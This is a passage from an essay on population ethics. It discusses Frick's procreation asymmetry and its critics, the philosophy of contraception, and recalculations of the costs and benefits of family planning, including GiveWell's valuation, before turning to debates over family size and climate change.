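The conditional does not yet explain why the mother should wait, since a child at 60 now and a different child at 90 later would both have lives worth living. Frick therefore adds that people can satisfy a standard to different degrees. A climber might manage with the kind of mask Edmund Hillary used in 1953, but anyone going to climb has reason to take a modern one instead. Having the modern mask is still no reason to climb. Likewise, a mother who will have a child has reason to have the one at 90 instead of the one at 60, but no reason to have either child instead of none.

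Helping people who already exist is different. Giving one person a large benefit is better than giving another a small one, but the small benefit would still be worth giving if it were the only option.

The two masks would serve the same climber, but the two children are different people, so Frick needs to explain why doing well by one child can be compared with doing less well by another. He answers that once anyone exists, we have reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible in absolute terms. A child at 60 falls further short of this than a child at 90, even if 60 is the best life the first child could have had.

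But a couple who have no child create no life that falls short, so the same reasoning might seem to favour having none. Frick avoids this by holding that the child's wellbeing gives no reason against creating a life worth living, and that the preference for the happier child applies only to people who will have a child anyway. This gives the verdicts he wants, but the shortfall in the less happy child's life then counts when the alternative is a happier child and not when the alternative is no child.

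Richard Chappell sees another problem with the absolute standard. A happy chicken's life contains much less than a human life, but this doesn't seem regrettable for the chicken's sake. If Frick instead judged each life by what was possible for that individual, a child with a happiness level of 60 who could never have done better might meet the standard more fully than a child at 90 who could have reached 120. The mother would then have reason to choose the less happy child.

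In a 2020 paper, Frick uses an example about wages to support the preference for the happier child. An employer can hire either of two people at the same wage, but one would lose most of it in income tax. Frick thinks the employer has reason to hire the other, who would be more adequately paid, even if both choices do the same amount of good. But the chance to pay someone adequately is not a reason to hire anyone in the first place.

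Aaron suspects that a dislike of high taxes explains this reaction, and tests this with an example of two graphic designers. One would receive $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000, and both amounts are clearly adequate. Each would buy the same computer, which costs the first designer $2,000 but the second $3,000 because the second must pay an import tax. Either designer would end up with the computer and $2,000. In Aaron's experience, people then think it makes no difference who gets the job.

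Frick could reply that once pay is adequate, higher pay is not more adequate. But he needs a life at 90 to satisfy its standard more fully than a life at 60, so he would have to explain why lives differ from pay, and the wage example would no longer help him.

### How much the "if" explains

Chappell also argues that Frick conflates two ideas. Frick objects that the total view treats people as interchangeable containers for wellbeing, and he takes this as a reason to deny that wellbeing is something to produce. But someone can reject the container comparison and still think a possible child's happiness is a reason to create that child. Each child's happiness would be a separate reason, for that child's sake, and another child's happiness would not replace it.

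Frick claims that nobody need regret the absence of a happy child. Chappell parodies this claim by replacing happiness with misery, as in the parody of Benatar. Frick answers that the child's misery is a reason against a world in which the child exists, and that people can have this reason even in a world where the child never exists. Chappell replies that the child's happiness could then be a reason in favour of a world in which the child exists. McMahan had made a similar reply to Bennett decades earlier.

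Aaron reaches the same result through the logic of the conditional. Suppose we also had this reason:

I have reason to make it false that (if I create a person, I do not make that person happy).

A conditional of this kind is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the only way to comply is to create a person and make that person happy. This principle is also conditional, but together with Frick's it gives reasons both to create happy people and to avoid creating miserable ones. Frick can reject the second principle, but he needs grounds beyond the intuition he is trying to explain.

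Bykvist and Campbell (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*. They consider Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors, but argue that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on another asymmetry, which it leaves unexplained and which in effect restates the first.

Aaron argues that the comparison with promises does not supply the missing grounds, because a happy life, unlike an ordinary kept promise, always contains something good for someone. Suppose someone is going to bring a friend cookies this afternoon. Promising to do so usually adds nothing good, because the friend gets the cookies anyway. If the promise would make the friend's terrible morning better, it does add something good, and then there is a reason to make it. So promises fit the idea that we should produce what is good.

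Chappell finds the comparison with promises disrespectful, since a promise can at best be kept and do no harm, and people are worth more than that. Frick's defenders can answer that he was comparing only the form of the two kinds of reason. This reasonably answers the charge of disrespect, but the comparison gives no independent evidence that reasons to create people have that form.

Aaron raises a related doubt about justice. Someone living alone has no reason to join a community merely to treat its members justly. So justice may give existing people no reason to take part in more of it, whereas everyone agrees there is reason to make existing people happier. Justice would then lack the contrast between existing people and new ones that Frick wanted to make less puzzling.

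Frick did not claim to have a decisive argument against people who think that happiness is a reason to create someone. His theory shows that one can accept both the asymmetry and the advice to wait without contradiction, which is an advance on Narveson. The objections show that the theory gives people little reason to accept the asymmetry unless they already find it plausible. Most participants in Spears's survey rejected the asymmetry, but Aaron thinks confounding factors invalidate the survey, so how many people find it plausible is in dispute. Aaron's *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023) offers another joint explanation of the asymmetry and the mother's choice.

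### Happiness as a permission

*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) gives happiness a different and weaker role than *Adding Happy People* does. Pummer distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. If a boulder is about to crush a stranger, the stranger's life is a reason that can require a bystander to help. If the bystander would lose both legs by helping, that loss permits them to refuse but doesn't require them to, whereas getting muddy shoes would not be enough to permit refusal.

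Pummer then considers whether to create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Amy could complain about being created to suffer, so her suffering is a reason that can require people not to create her. If no reason counted in favor of creating her, doing so would be wrong, and so would almost any ordinary birth. Her happiness can make it permissible to create her despite the suffering, but it cannot require anyone to do so, because she has no complaint if she never exists. A couple may therefore have a child like Amy or have no child.

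On Frick's theory, Amy's suffering gives no reason against creating her, since her life as a whole is worth living. Pummer counts suffering as a reason against creating someone even if their life would be good, and uses this to solve the non-identity problem. Suppose the mother who can wait would have an equally happy child either way, but the earlier child would also have headaches. The headaches are a reason that can require her to wait, and the earlier child's happiness is no greater than the later child's.

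This solution depends on a difference in suffering. If the earlier child would have 20 happy years and the later child 60, with no suffering in either life, it is harder to see why the mother would have to wait. Frick's preference for the happier child also covers this case.

The two theories also differ about the value of a birth. Pummer addresses only what people may do and leaves open whether the world is better with Amy in it. Frick thinks that whether one outcome is better than another depends on the reasons people have to bring about one instead of the other. He thinks people have no reason to create happy people, and infers that creating them does not make the world better, other things being equal.

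### The survival of humanity

If happy lives do not make the world better, it may seem unclear why human extinction would be so bad, apart from the harm to people alive at the time. Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, and many will die horribly and too early. But without extinction, others will survive them. On the total view, this matters because the survivors and their descendants could have a vast number of good lives.

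Frick gives another explanation in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art may be. On his view, the right response to such a thing is to preserve it, and we do not have to make as much of it as possible, just as valuing a cathedral does not commit us to building copies.

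The two explanations have different implications when survival is not in question. Pummer describes a choice between a future with 10²⁰ happy people and one with 10⁴⁰. On the total view, people alive now would have to accept enormous losses to bring about the larger population. Frick's argument gives them no reason to accept any loss if humanity would survive equally long in both futures.

On Frick's argument, the importance of a birth also depends on how many other people are having children. When millions of couples are having them, one more child makes no difference to whether humanity survives. If only a few hundred people were left, or if almost everyone had stopped having children, the same birth could matter a great deal. This would be true even if the child's life went equally well in both cases and affected nobody else's wellbeing.

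That is a form of contextualism about births, but unlike in Hurka's version, the extra importance comes from what the birth does for humanity, and the child's happiness need not add any value. Hurka's comparison with endangered animals fits this explanation better than it fits his own.

The reason to preserve humanity applies to people as a group, so it does not settle which of them should have children. Suppose 1,000 couples are left and 600 of them must have children for humanity to survive. Another couple has no such reason to have children if 600 are already doing so, but if only 599 are, one more birth could determine whether humanity survives. A small population is not a problem in itself unless it keeps shrinking.

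Even when survival is at stake, the reason can conflict with Frick's conditional principle about individual children. If the last generations would have wretched lives, the value of humanity would count in favour of having children, while the principle would count against it. A critic might add that a couple who have a child for humanity's sake are using the child as a means, which is Frick's own complaint about the total view. The couple can answer that people have children for many reasons and still love them for their own sake. That is a good answer if the child will have a good life, but it is much less convincing if the couple expect the child to suffer.

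The meaning of "humanity" also matters. Frick imagines a series of human generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that the one before it existed. According to *‘Humanity’*, he thinks the species would survive in this case but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost, and he does not define the term himself. If the valuable thing includes knowledge and traditions as well as human beings, preserving it takes more than births and might require a larger population than preserving the species does.

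In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek reject Frick's assumption that never existing cannot harm merely possible people. Frick uses this assumption to deny that the loss of their lives is part of what makes causing extinction wrong. But even someone who counts those lives can agree with him that humanity has a further value of its own. Suppose another species replaced humanity and had as many lives, equally good. On the total view, nothing would be lost overall. Anyone who thinks something valuable would still be lost has a reason to care about human survival that does not depend on the number of happy lives.

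## Contraception, 1975 to 2026

If a good life is good in itself, contraception that prevents such a life prevents something good. Many people reject the premise for this reason, since they see nothing to regret when a couple uses a condom. In *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1975) accepted the implication and tried to show that it is less alarming than it sounds.

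### Glad to have been born

The Golden Rule is that we should treat others as we wish them to treat us. Hare extends it to the past, so that we should also do to others what we are glad they did to us. Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth. So, other things being equal, we should not end a pregnancy that would produce someone who would be glad to be alive.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning counts against contraception and celibacy, since we are also glad that our parents had sex and did so without contraception. Even monks and nuns would have a duty to have children. Hare agrees that the argument produces a duty to procreate as well as a duty not to abort. He thinks it matters little that the sperm and egg are still in different places. If someone has a duty to open a door that needs two keys, it makes no difference that one is already in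 the lock and the other is in his trousers.

Hare answers that both duties are easily outweighed, because couples cannot have every possible child and having one often means not having another. He suggests imagining that you will live all the lives affected, one after another, with no life in the place of anyone who never exists. If a pregnancy has an 80% chance (Hare's figure for a normal case) of producing a child with a wellbeing of 60, continuing it is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. If ending it would create a 40% chance of a later child at 60 who would otherwise never exist, ending it is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24. But if an illness meant that the first child would have a wellbeing of only 20, continuing would be worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, and ending the pregnancy would be better.

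Contraception is easier to justify than abortion on this account. A single act of sex has only a small chance of producing a child, and a couple who don't conceive now may do so soon afterwards, whereas an abortion follows weeks or months in which no other child could have begun. On the total view, the duty to have children also stops where one more person would burden others by more than that person's life is worth. Hare expected this limit to be fairly restrictive. He left open whether one couple's child could make up for a child that another couple don't have. If so, monks and nuns have a good defence for having no children, as long as other people have enough.

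This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a couple whose next child would be happy and burden nobody would still have a duty to have it. The weak point is inferring a duty from gladness, since people are glad of many things that nobody owed them, such as a kidney donated by a stranger. Being glad to be alive is good evidence that one's life is good, but it doesn't show that one's parents had a duty to create it.

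### Whether contraception has a victim

In *Why Abortion is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis tries to condemn abortion without condemning contraception. He argues that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. On this view, abortion is nearly always seriously wrong because a fetus has such a future, but before conception there is no victim to lose one. Choosing either the sperm or the egg as the victim would be arbitrary. If each separately lost a future, contraception would destroy two futures when only one person could have been born. The victim can't be a sperm and egg together either, because there are millions of possible pairs and no actual one.

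Alastair Norcross (1990), in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception*, replies with a story about two prisoners due to die by poison gas at noon. One second before noon, a computer will choose one of them at random and close the vent in his cell to save him. An official unplugs the computer first, and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, yet the official's act is as bad as killing one person. Norcross also imagines two people who will die unless they fuse into one. Anyone who keeps them apart deprives both of the same future, so a sperm and an egg could share a future too.

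Norcross is criticizing Marquis's argument against abortion, not contraception itself. The people in his examples already exist and want to live, which is a good reason to treat sperm and eggs differently. But Marquis cannot easily use that reason, because an early fetus doesn't want anything either.

Marquis has a better defence of contraception. He grants that it prevents a possible future of value, but says that nobody has a duty to maximise the number of such futures. A supporter of the total view can agree that contraception has no victim and still think that it sometimes leaves the world less good.

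### What a loss would and would not justify

A birth can make the world better without the parents being obliged to have the child, as in the earlier example of the eleventh person. A couple who use contraception can therefore leave the world less good without wronging anybody. A child who never exists has no claim on them, and other people who might benefit from the birth have no claim on the mother's body. The same may be true of someone who declines to donate a kidney.

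State interference needs still more justification. Even if a couple had a duty to have a child, it would not follow that the government should enforce it, since many duties, such as loyalty to a friend, are not for governments to enforce. Officials cannot know how a particular child's life would go, and to enforce the duty they would have to control sex and pregnancy. So a person can consistently believe both that contraception sometimes prevents something valuable and that everyone should be free to use it.

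A woman's right to use contraception does not show that the life it prevents would have had no value. This matters for donors, who decide what to fund rather than what people may do. Greaves includes funding condoms in poor countries among the choices that require a view about the value of extra lives.

### The change at Cairo

Early family-planning programmes often measured success by the number of births prevented, the same outcome Enke had put a price on. Targets based on this measure encouraged coercion. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials with quotas to fill carried out millions of sterilisations, many of them forced.

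In 1994, governments at a United Nations conference in Cairo agreed to put people's reproductive choices first. They could still have goals for population growth but were not to impose quotas on clinics for recruiting clients. Kohler and Behrman (2014), in *Benefits and Costs of the Population and Demography Targets*, quote the conference's aim of enabling women and men "to exercise free and informed choice" among methods.

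Programmes now commonly aim to reduce unmet need for contraception. A woman has an unmet need if she could become pregnant, uses no contraception, and wants either to have no more children or to wait at least two years before having a child. The measure is based on what she wants rather than on the population a government would prefer. The 1994 Cairo population conference changed the view of who should decide about births, but it did not settle the value of a prevented birth.

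### A benefit-cost study, recalculated

Kohler and Behrman estimated that meeting all unmet need for modern contraception in developing countries would cost an extra $3.6 billion a year and return $90 to $150 for every dollar spent. The publisher's summary of their work, in *Post-2015 Consensus*, gives a single figure of $120.

The upper estimate consists of $180 billion from better health and $360 billion from faster growth in income per head. Together these make $540 billion, or $150 per dollar, although the published table gives the total as $470 billion. The health benefits come from preventing the loss of 36 million healthy years of life, valued at $5,000 each. The lower estimate supposedly values them at $1,000 each, which would give $36 billion, but the study reports $110 billion. The upper figures are easier to reproduce, and they divide as follows:

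| Benefit | Billions of dollars a year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Women's health | 62 | fewer and safer pregnancies |
| Newborns' health | 119 | fewer births and better spacing |
| Income per head | 360 | mainly fewer births, partly women's schooling and work |

The figure for newborns looks much too high. The programme would prevent 21.8 million unplanned births and 640,000 newborn deaths, or 2.9 deaths per 100 births prevented. Newborns ordinarily died at about that rate in many poor countries at the time, so most of the deaths prevented are probably those of babies who would never be conceived. Their families would avoid a bereavement, but no baby would gain the 37 healthy years credited for each death. Better spacing can save babies who do exist, but the study doesn't separate the two effects. Without the benefits counted for newborns, the total is $422 billion.

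The study also leaves out the lives of the roughly 21 million babies who would have survived their first weeks. How much this matters depends on how many births the programme prevents altogether and how many it only delays. A woman who uses contraception to wait usually has a different child later. On the total view, there is no loss if that child's life is equally good, and there is a gain if better spacing makes the child healthier. Delay can still reduce the number of people, because some postponed births never happen and because generations become longer. A century fits four generations if parents have children at 25, but only about three if they wait until 30.

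The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) offers a rough way to separate the two. It estimates that, of the unintended pregnancies that contraception prevents in poor countries, 40% would have ended in abortion, 15% in miscarriage, 30% in a birth earlier than the mother wanted and 15% in a birth she never wanted. So about a third of the prevented births are never made up later. If that share applies to the 21.8 million, 7.3 million of those births never happen and women postpone the other 14.5 million.

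At 37 healthy years each and $5,000 a year, the 7.3 million lives are worth about $1,346 billion. The result then depends on how much of this one counts:

| How a prevented life counts | Total benefit, billions of dollars | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| as a loss, at full value | −924 | −257 |
| as a loss, at a fifth of full value | 153 | 43 |
| as neutral | 422 | 117 |
| as a gain, at a fifth of full value | 691 | 192 |

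The last row fits the view that the neutral level is above these children's wellbeing, or Benatar's view that every birth is a harm. The total turns negative once a prevented life counts for more than about 31% of its full value. These figures also exclude the descendants those people would have had.

The $360 billion from growth is the least certain figure, and much depends on it. It measures income per head, which rises partly because fewer people share what is produced. Without it, the benefits to women's health are still worth 17 times the cost, but counting prevented lives at 5% of full value would cancel them. But the study's estimate of benefits also excludes the value of a woman's freedom to decide for herself and any environmental benefits of slower population growth.

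Some savings from contraception don't depend on growth. Guttmacher Institute's *Costs and Benefits* estimates that each additional dollar spent on contraception in low- and middle-income countries saves about $3 in pregnancy and newborn care. These savings are effects on other people, so they don't measure what a prevented life is worth.

### GiveWell's zero

GiveWell values a year of modern contraception at 0.7 units, where one unit is roughly the value of doubling a person's income for a year. Better health contributes 0.23 units, women's earnings 0.05, more resources for existing children 0.19, and less worry and more control for women 0.23. The gain to existing children comes from births that never happen. GiveWell counts lower child mortality only for better-timed births, so preventing a birth doesn't count as preventing a child's death. It leaves out effects on national economic growth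 because it doesn't count them for other programmes and finds them too hard to estimate.

It also gives no weight to the lives prevented, and warns that a weight of 20% would make the programmes do more harm than good. A year of contraception prevents about 0.05 unwanted births, so at a 20% weight the loss is 0.01 of a life. That outweighs the 0.7 units of benefit if a whole life is worth more than 70 units. At full weight, the loss would then be more than five times the benefit.

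GiveWell says that experts disagree and that it is very unsure. It chose zero partly because most of the staff and donors it consulted were comfortable with that, many of them out of respect for women's autonomy. It also noted that many people in poor countries want no more children, and that their governments support family planning.

A reader commenting on a post by MSI Reproductive Choices, a charity that provides contraception and abortion, objected that uncertainty should lead to a middle value instead of zero. The reader added that parents who want no more children may find the burden too great, which doesn't mean the child's life would be worth nothing. GiveWell had already counted greater control over childbearing as a benefit, so using autonomy to cancel the loss would count it twice.

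A donor who chooses malaria nets over contraception doesn't stop anyone from using contraception, so respect for women's choices cannot by itself justify setting the value of a prevented life at zero. But zero is an extreme value only if negative values are ruled out, and antinatalists would choose a negative one. People who find neutrality convincing can also reasonably use zero because they think it is correct.

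Another commenter worried that counting births that don't happen as a loss would make economic development look bad, since richer countries have fewer births. The critic answered that this would be one drawback of development, which its benefits could outweigh. That seems fair, and the benefits of contraception could outweigh the same drawback. GiveWell lets readers enter their own weight in its model.

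Some evaluators avoid the issue through their choice of measure. Rethink Priorities assessed Lafiya Nigeria, a charity that trains health workers to provide injectable contraceptives in remote areas. It estimated that the cost of preventing an unintended pregnancy would fall from $23 at the start of 2025 to $12 by the end of 2026. This measure counts a pregnancy the same whether it would have ended in an abortion, a birth two years too soon or a birth the mother never wanted.

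### Farmed animals

Some donors who care about animals support family planning because a smaller population will eat fewer animals. A person who would live for 62 years and eat 2.6 chickens and 26 fish a year would eat about 1,770 animals in total. If preventing an unintended pregnancy costs $25 and always prevents a birth, each dollar spares about 70 animals. GiveWell estimates that only 15% of these pregnancies would have led to births that later births don't replace, which lowers the number to about 11. It falls further because lower demand makes meat cheaper, so other people eat more.

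If the animals a person eats have bad lives, those lives can outweigh even a very good human life. On the total view, 1,770 animals with an average wellbeing of −0.034 would cancel out one person with a wellbeing of 60. But the same reasoning counts against saving children from malaria, since they will also grow up to eat animals. A larger human population may also change the number of wild animals, but nobody has established whether it would raise or lower it.

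Most of the animals spared, like future people, do not exist yet, so donors who count the animals' suffering but ignore future people's happiness need a reason for the difference. The procreation asymmetry is one such reason if the animals would have bad lives and the people good ones. Donors who reject the asymmetry have to count the lost human lives as well.

### Funding since 2025

For years the United States was the largest government donor to family planning abroad, and Congress provided about $600 million a year. In January 2025 the new administration froze foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, which ran most of the programmes.

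According to GiveWell's *Family Planning Mobile Outreach* (2026), about 80 million women in low- and middle-income countries had unmet demand for contraception in 2024. Another 136 million wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using a modern method, sometimes by choice. The total of 216 million is close to the 215 million that Kohler and Behrman used for 2008.

GiveWell began funding mobile clinics in Nigeria and Sierra Leone in September 2025. *MSI Reproductive Choices* (2025) estimates that the clinics are 10 to 14 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, still giving the lives that contraception prevents a value of zero. GiveWell hopes the grant and a separate evaluation will inform at least $5 million a year of later funding, a small fraction of what the United States used to provide.

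GiveWell wants to find out whether free supplies lead more women to use contraception or only replace what they would have obtained elsewhere. The earlier evidence is weak. In the five programmes behind GiveWell's estimate, the effect of a year of contraception ranged from 0.59 fewer unintended pregnancies in Bangladesh to 0.57 more in Zambia, where the study was small. A comment on GiveWell's *New podcast episode* (2025) mentions a large trial in Burkina Faso in which free contraception did not change birth rates. If a programme prevents no births, no potential lives are lost, but it also doesn't bring the benefits that depend on smaller families.

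## Sustainability and family size, 2009 to 2026

Kohler and Behrman left environmental benefits out of their estimate of what contraception is worth. Many people who favour small families do so mainly for those benefits. A child born today will use energy, land and water, as will any descendants. These effects on others could outweigh the good in the child's own life.

### Charging parents for their descendants

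In *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009), Murtaugh and Schlax, a statistician and a climate scientist at Oregon State University, estimated the climate effect of having a child. They held each parent responsible for half of a child's carbon dioxide emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, an eighth of each great-grandchild's, and so on. The share halves with every generation, but the number of descendants roughly doubles when people have two children each, so the total emissions attributed to the parent hardly fall from one generation to the next.

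A simplified version of their method shows how this adds up. Suppose everyone lives for 80 years, and let R be the average number of daughters per woman, allowing for early deaths. The years of life that one child adds to a parent's account are:

40 + 40R + 40R² + … = 40 / (1 − R)

The first 40 years in the sum are half of the child's own life. Murtaugh and Schlax used United Nations projections in which American women end up with 1.85 children each, which makes R about 0.915 and the sum about 470 years. Their simulations of 10,000 family lines gave the same number. Americans emitted about 20 tonnes each in 2005, and at that rate each child adds 9,441 tonnes to the emissions attributed to a parent, or 5.7 times what the parent emits in a lifetime. About 800 tonnes of this comes from the child and the rest from later generations.

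The result therefore depends heavily on how many children the descendants have. American women had about 1.6 children each in 2023. If that rate continued, R would be about 0.79, the sum would be about 190 years, and the total would be under 4,000 tonnes even if Americans never cut their emissions.

Emissions per person matter even more. Murtaugh and Schlax reached the total of 9,441 tonnes by assuming that these emissions stay at their 2005 level forever. The total was 562 tonnes when they assumed a steady fall to 0.5 tonnes a year by 2100, and 12,730 tonnes when they assumed a 50% rise by then. The total also depends on the country. A child in Bangladesh adds only 56 tonnes at constant emissions.

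The calculation became famous in a different form when Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, compared ways people in rich countries can reduce their emissions. They reported that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes a year, compared with 2.4 for living without a car, 1.6 for skipping a return transatlantic flight and 0.8 for a plant-based diet.

The 58.6 is what one gets by dividing Murtaugh and Schlax's constant-emissions totals by the parent's life expectancy and averaging three countries. Doing the same with their falling-emissions totals gives a much smaller number:

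| Country | Tonnes a year, constant emissions | Tonnes a year, falling emissions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 118 | 7.0 |
| Russia | 34 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 24 | 2.7 |
| Average | 58.6 | 4.6 |

Cripps also gives 7 tonnes a year for the United States and 1.4 for France in *Why it can be OK to have kids in the climate emergency*. At 7 tonnes, an American couple would still save more by having one fewer child than by giving up a car, but not 50 times more. The comparison is also misleading about timing, because giving up a car reduces emissions this year, whereas most of the 58.6 tonnes comes from people not yet born, spread over a century or more.

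### Whose emissions they are

In a comment on the 2017 article, van Basshuysen and Brandstedt (2018) objected that the method counts the same emissions several times. If a woman takes a flight, all of the flight's emissions are counted in her own total, again in her parents' totals, half each, and again in her four grandparents'. Adding up everyone's totals would give far more carbon dioxide than the world emits. Pinkert and Sticker, in *Procreation, Footprint and Responsibility for Climate Change*, argue that such double counting defeats the main purpose of a carbon footprint.

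If each generation answers for its own emissions, parents are responsible for what their children emit while growing up, and perhaps for the emissions those children cannot avoid as adults. On a University of Bristol blog, Sticker and Pinkert cite an estimate made on this basis of about 45 tonnes per parent over a lifetime, the same as one return flight across the Atlantic every four years. In *Reply to Comment on 'The climate mitigation gap'*, Wynes and Nicholas (2018) accepted that there were problems in allocating responsibility, but answered that people alive today have a special responsibility because they are the last who can keep emissions within international targets.

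Double counting is a good objection to holding one parent responsible for 9,441 tonnes. It is weaker when a couple only want to know what difference their choice makes, because if they don't have the child, the child's emissions never happen, whoever would have been to blame for them. The couple still need a realistic forecast. Suppose an American born in 2026 emits 16 tonnes in the first year, and emissions per person fall steadily to zero in 2050. The child will emit about 190 tonnes, and later descendants will emit none. If emissions reach zero in 2070 instead, the child will emit about 350 tonnes and later descendants only a little. Both totals are far below Murtaugh and Schlax's main figure of 18,882 tonnes for the two parents together.

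In *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, Olsaretti and Trifan (2025) argue that there is no morally neutral way to measure a child's carbon footprint. They imagine Pat and Pam, who have no car, eat no meat and decide to have a child, and Noa and Neil, who drive an SUV, fly often and have no children. Some philosophers think both couples use more than their fair share of emissions. Olsaretti and Trifan reply that every society needs new workers and taxpayers, so Noa and Neil will benefit from the child too. They conclude that all four adults should share the burden of giving the child a fair allowance of emissions, and they think this reasoning probably covers one child per family.

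Olsaretti and Trifan don't conclude that Pat and Pam can ignore the climate when deciding how many children to have. People who are well placed to prevent serious harm often have reason to do so, even if others caused it. Pat and Pam may therefore have weighty reasons to have one fewer child because people like Noa and Neil are not doing their part. Olsaretti and Trifan leave open whether those reasons amount to a duty.

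### The case for small families

Philosophers who recommend small families base their case on the harm that extra people do to others. They rarely deny that children's lives have value, and most oppose coercion. In *Toward a Small Family Ethic* (2016), Travis Rieder argues that there are moral reasons to keep families small. Sarah Conly argues that people have a fundamental interest in having a child, but that one child satisfies it, so it cannot justify having more when more would harm others. Trevor Hedberg argues that if people have a duty to reduce their own emissions, there is no good reason to exempt decisions about children. Pinkert and Sticker write in *Procreative Prerogatives and Climate Change* that many academics in this debate think one or two children per couple are still permissible.

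Philip Cafaro, who thinks people should stop at one child, relies on an estimate by Lianos and Pseiridis that the sustainable population is about 3.1 billion for the world and 45 million for the United States, which now has 341 million people. Stanbury (2024) sets out Cafaro's argument and then criticises it in *Population, Climate Change and the Philosopher's Message*.

The estimate assumes a fixed limit on total consumption:

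number of people × consumption per person = limit

The sustainable population depends on the living standard chosen and the technology assumed. With 3.1 billion people consuming $9,000 a year each, the limit on total consumption is about $28 trillion a year. Allowing everyone $18,000 would halve the sustainable population to 1.55 billion. If consumption stayed at $9,000 each, halving the environmental damage per dollar consumed would raise the sustainable population to 6.2 billion.

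The 45 million Americans in this estimate would also have to live on $9,000 a year each, compared with about $90,000 now. Together, the smaller population and lower standard of living would cut American consumption by almost 99%. The estimate is a weak guide to family size, because a couple who accepted it would also have to change nearly everything else about their lives.

Stanbury accepts that the world is overpopulated but thinks philosophers should not tell people to have at most one child. Such advice would put pressure mostly on women, especially poor women who lack reliable contraception. It would also repeat the history of campaigns to reduce births that singled out poor people and ethnic minorities. It could lead more parents to choose sons, as happened under China's one-child policy, when about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls. These are serious objections to a public campaign,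 but they don't show that a particular couple has no environmental reason to have a small family.

Wynes and Nicholas say that emissions must fall to 2.1 tonnes per person by 2050. Brandstedt (2018), in *Reproductive choices and climate change*, raises a different problem, which is that if one child puts a parent far over that budget, a conscientious person should have no children, and if everyone reasoned this way humanity would die out. Defenders of small families can answer that a reason to have one fewer child today need not hold at every population size. As births became rare, each would cause less total environmental harm and contribute more to humanity's survival, which Frick thinks is valuable for its own sake.

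### Whether population can change fast enough

Stanbury repeats the claim that half a birth less per woman worldwide would provide almost a third of the emissions cuts needed to avoid catastrophic climate change. Spears and fellow economist Michael Geruso reject this reasoning in their 2025 book *After the Spike*. They argue that warming stops only when net emissions reach zero, which must happen within decades, while a change in birth rates takes generations to change population size much. By then emissions per person should be close to zero, and once they reach zero, another billion people would add no emissions.

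With three colleagues, Spears and Geruso also modelled the effect. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, start with a simple formula:

total emissions = past emissions + E / (d − g)

If emissions per person fall at a yearly rate d and the population grows at a yearly rate g, future emissions total E / (d − g), where E is the world's emissions this year. Suppose emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2%. Future emissions are then E / 0.02, or 50 times this year's, which is roughly as much as humanity has emitted so far. If the population stopped shrinking immediately, they would be E / 0.018, or about 56 times this year's. Total emissions, past and future, would rise by only 5% or 6%.

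They then used a full model of the climate and the economy to compare two futures. In one, the population follows the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and keeps shrinking afterwards. In the other, every country with a birth rate below replacement jumps to replacement immediately, and the world population eventually settles at about 13.5 billion. Even after such an unrealistic jump, the two populations do not differ by more than 10% until 2080. By 2200 the larger one has about 6 billion more people, a difference of 90%. Warming by 2200 is:

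| Climate policy | Shrinking population | Stable population |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C |
| Weak policies | 5.89°C | 6.36°C |

If ambitious policies keep warming in 2100 just above 2°C, the futures with and without the extra people are identical to three decimal places. Under current policies, the extra people raise yearly climate damage in 2200 by less than 4%. If climate damage were a tenth of the world's output, that increase would be less than 0.4% of output.

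The extra births happen mostly in countries with low fertility, which tend to have high emissions. When Budolfson and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of warming with a stable population rose from 4.25°C to 4.29°C. They also assumed that a larger population would not develop clean energy any faster, although faster development would have strengthened their case. Other economists have found larger effects, but partly by letting populations change faster than seems possible. One study compared populations of 8 billion and 12 billion in 2060, but the United Nations gives a 95% chance that the population that year will be between 9.7 and 10.7 billion.

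This is strong evidence against treating lower birth rates as climate policy. It is weaker evidence that extra people would be harmless if climate policy failed, because adding almost half a degree to 5.89 degrees of warming could matter a great deal. Nearly twice as many people would also live through the warming. Whether that counts against the extra births depends partly on whether the extra people would still have good lives.

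The effect could even reverse. If people learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, a larger population could remove what earlier generations left at a lower cost per person, because that amount is fixed. Budolfson and colleagues left this possibility out of their main results.

The child in the earlier example would still emit 190 or 350 tonnes before the world reached net zero. These emissions matter, but a couple can compare them with those from flying or driving, and the total no longer includes centuries of descendants.

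### Land, water and other species

The net-zero reply works because emissions per person can fall to zero, but it doesn't extend to land and water, which everyone needs to live. In *Family planning a major environmental impact* (2009), Murtaugh noted that his calculations also apply to fresh water, and that continued use is a much more reasonable assumption for water than for carbon.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes long avoided the subject of population when speaking about climate change, because most recent emissions came from rich countries with low birth rates. In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*, Oreskes explains that the loss of wildlife changed her mind. People destroy habitats mainly by moving into them, and population growth is one reason this happens in poorer countries.

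Partha Dasgupta, the economist whose two-stage method for comparing populations Broome criticised, put the general problem into a formula in a 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the British government. Humanity is using nature faster than it can recover when:

N × y / α > G

Here N is the number of people, y is output per person, α is the output people get from each unit of nature they use, and G is the rate at which nature regenerates. The review reported that maintaining current living standards would take 1.6 Earths. If nothing else changed, closing that gap would require 38% fewer people or 60% more output from each unit of nature.

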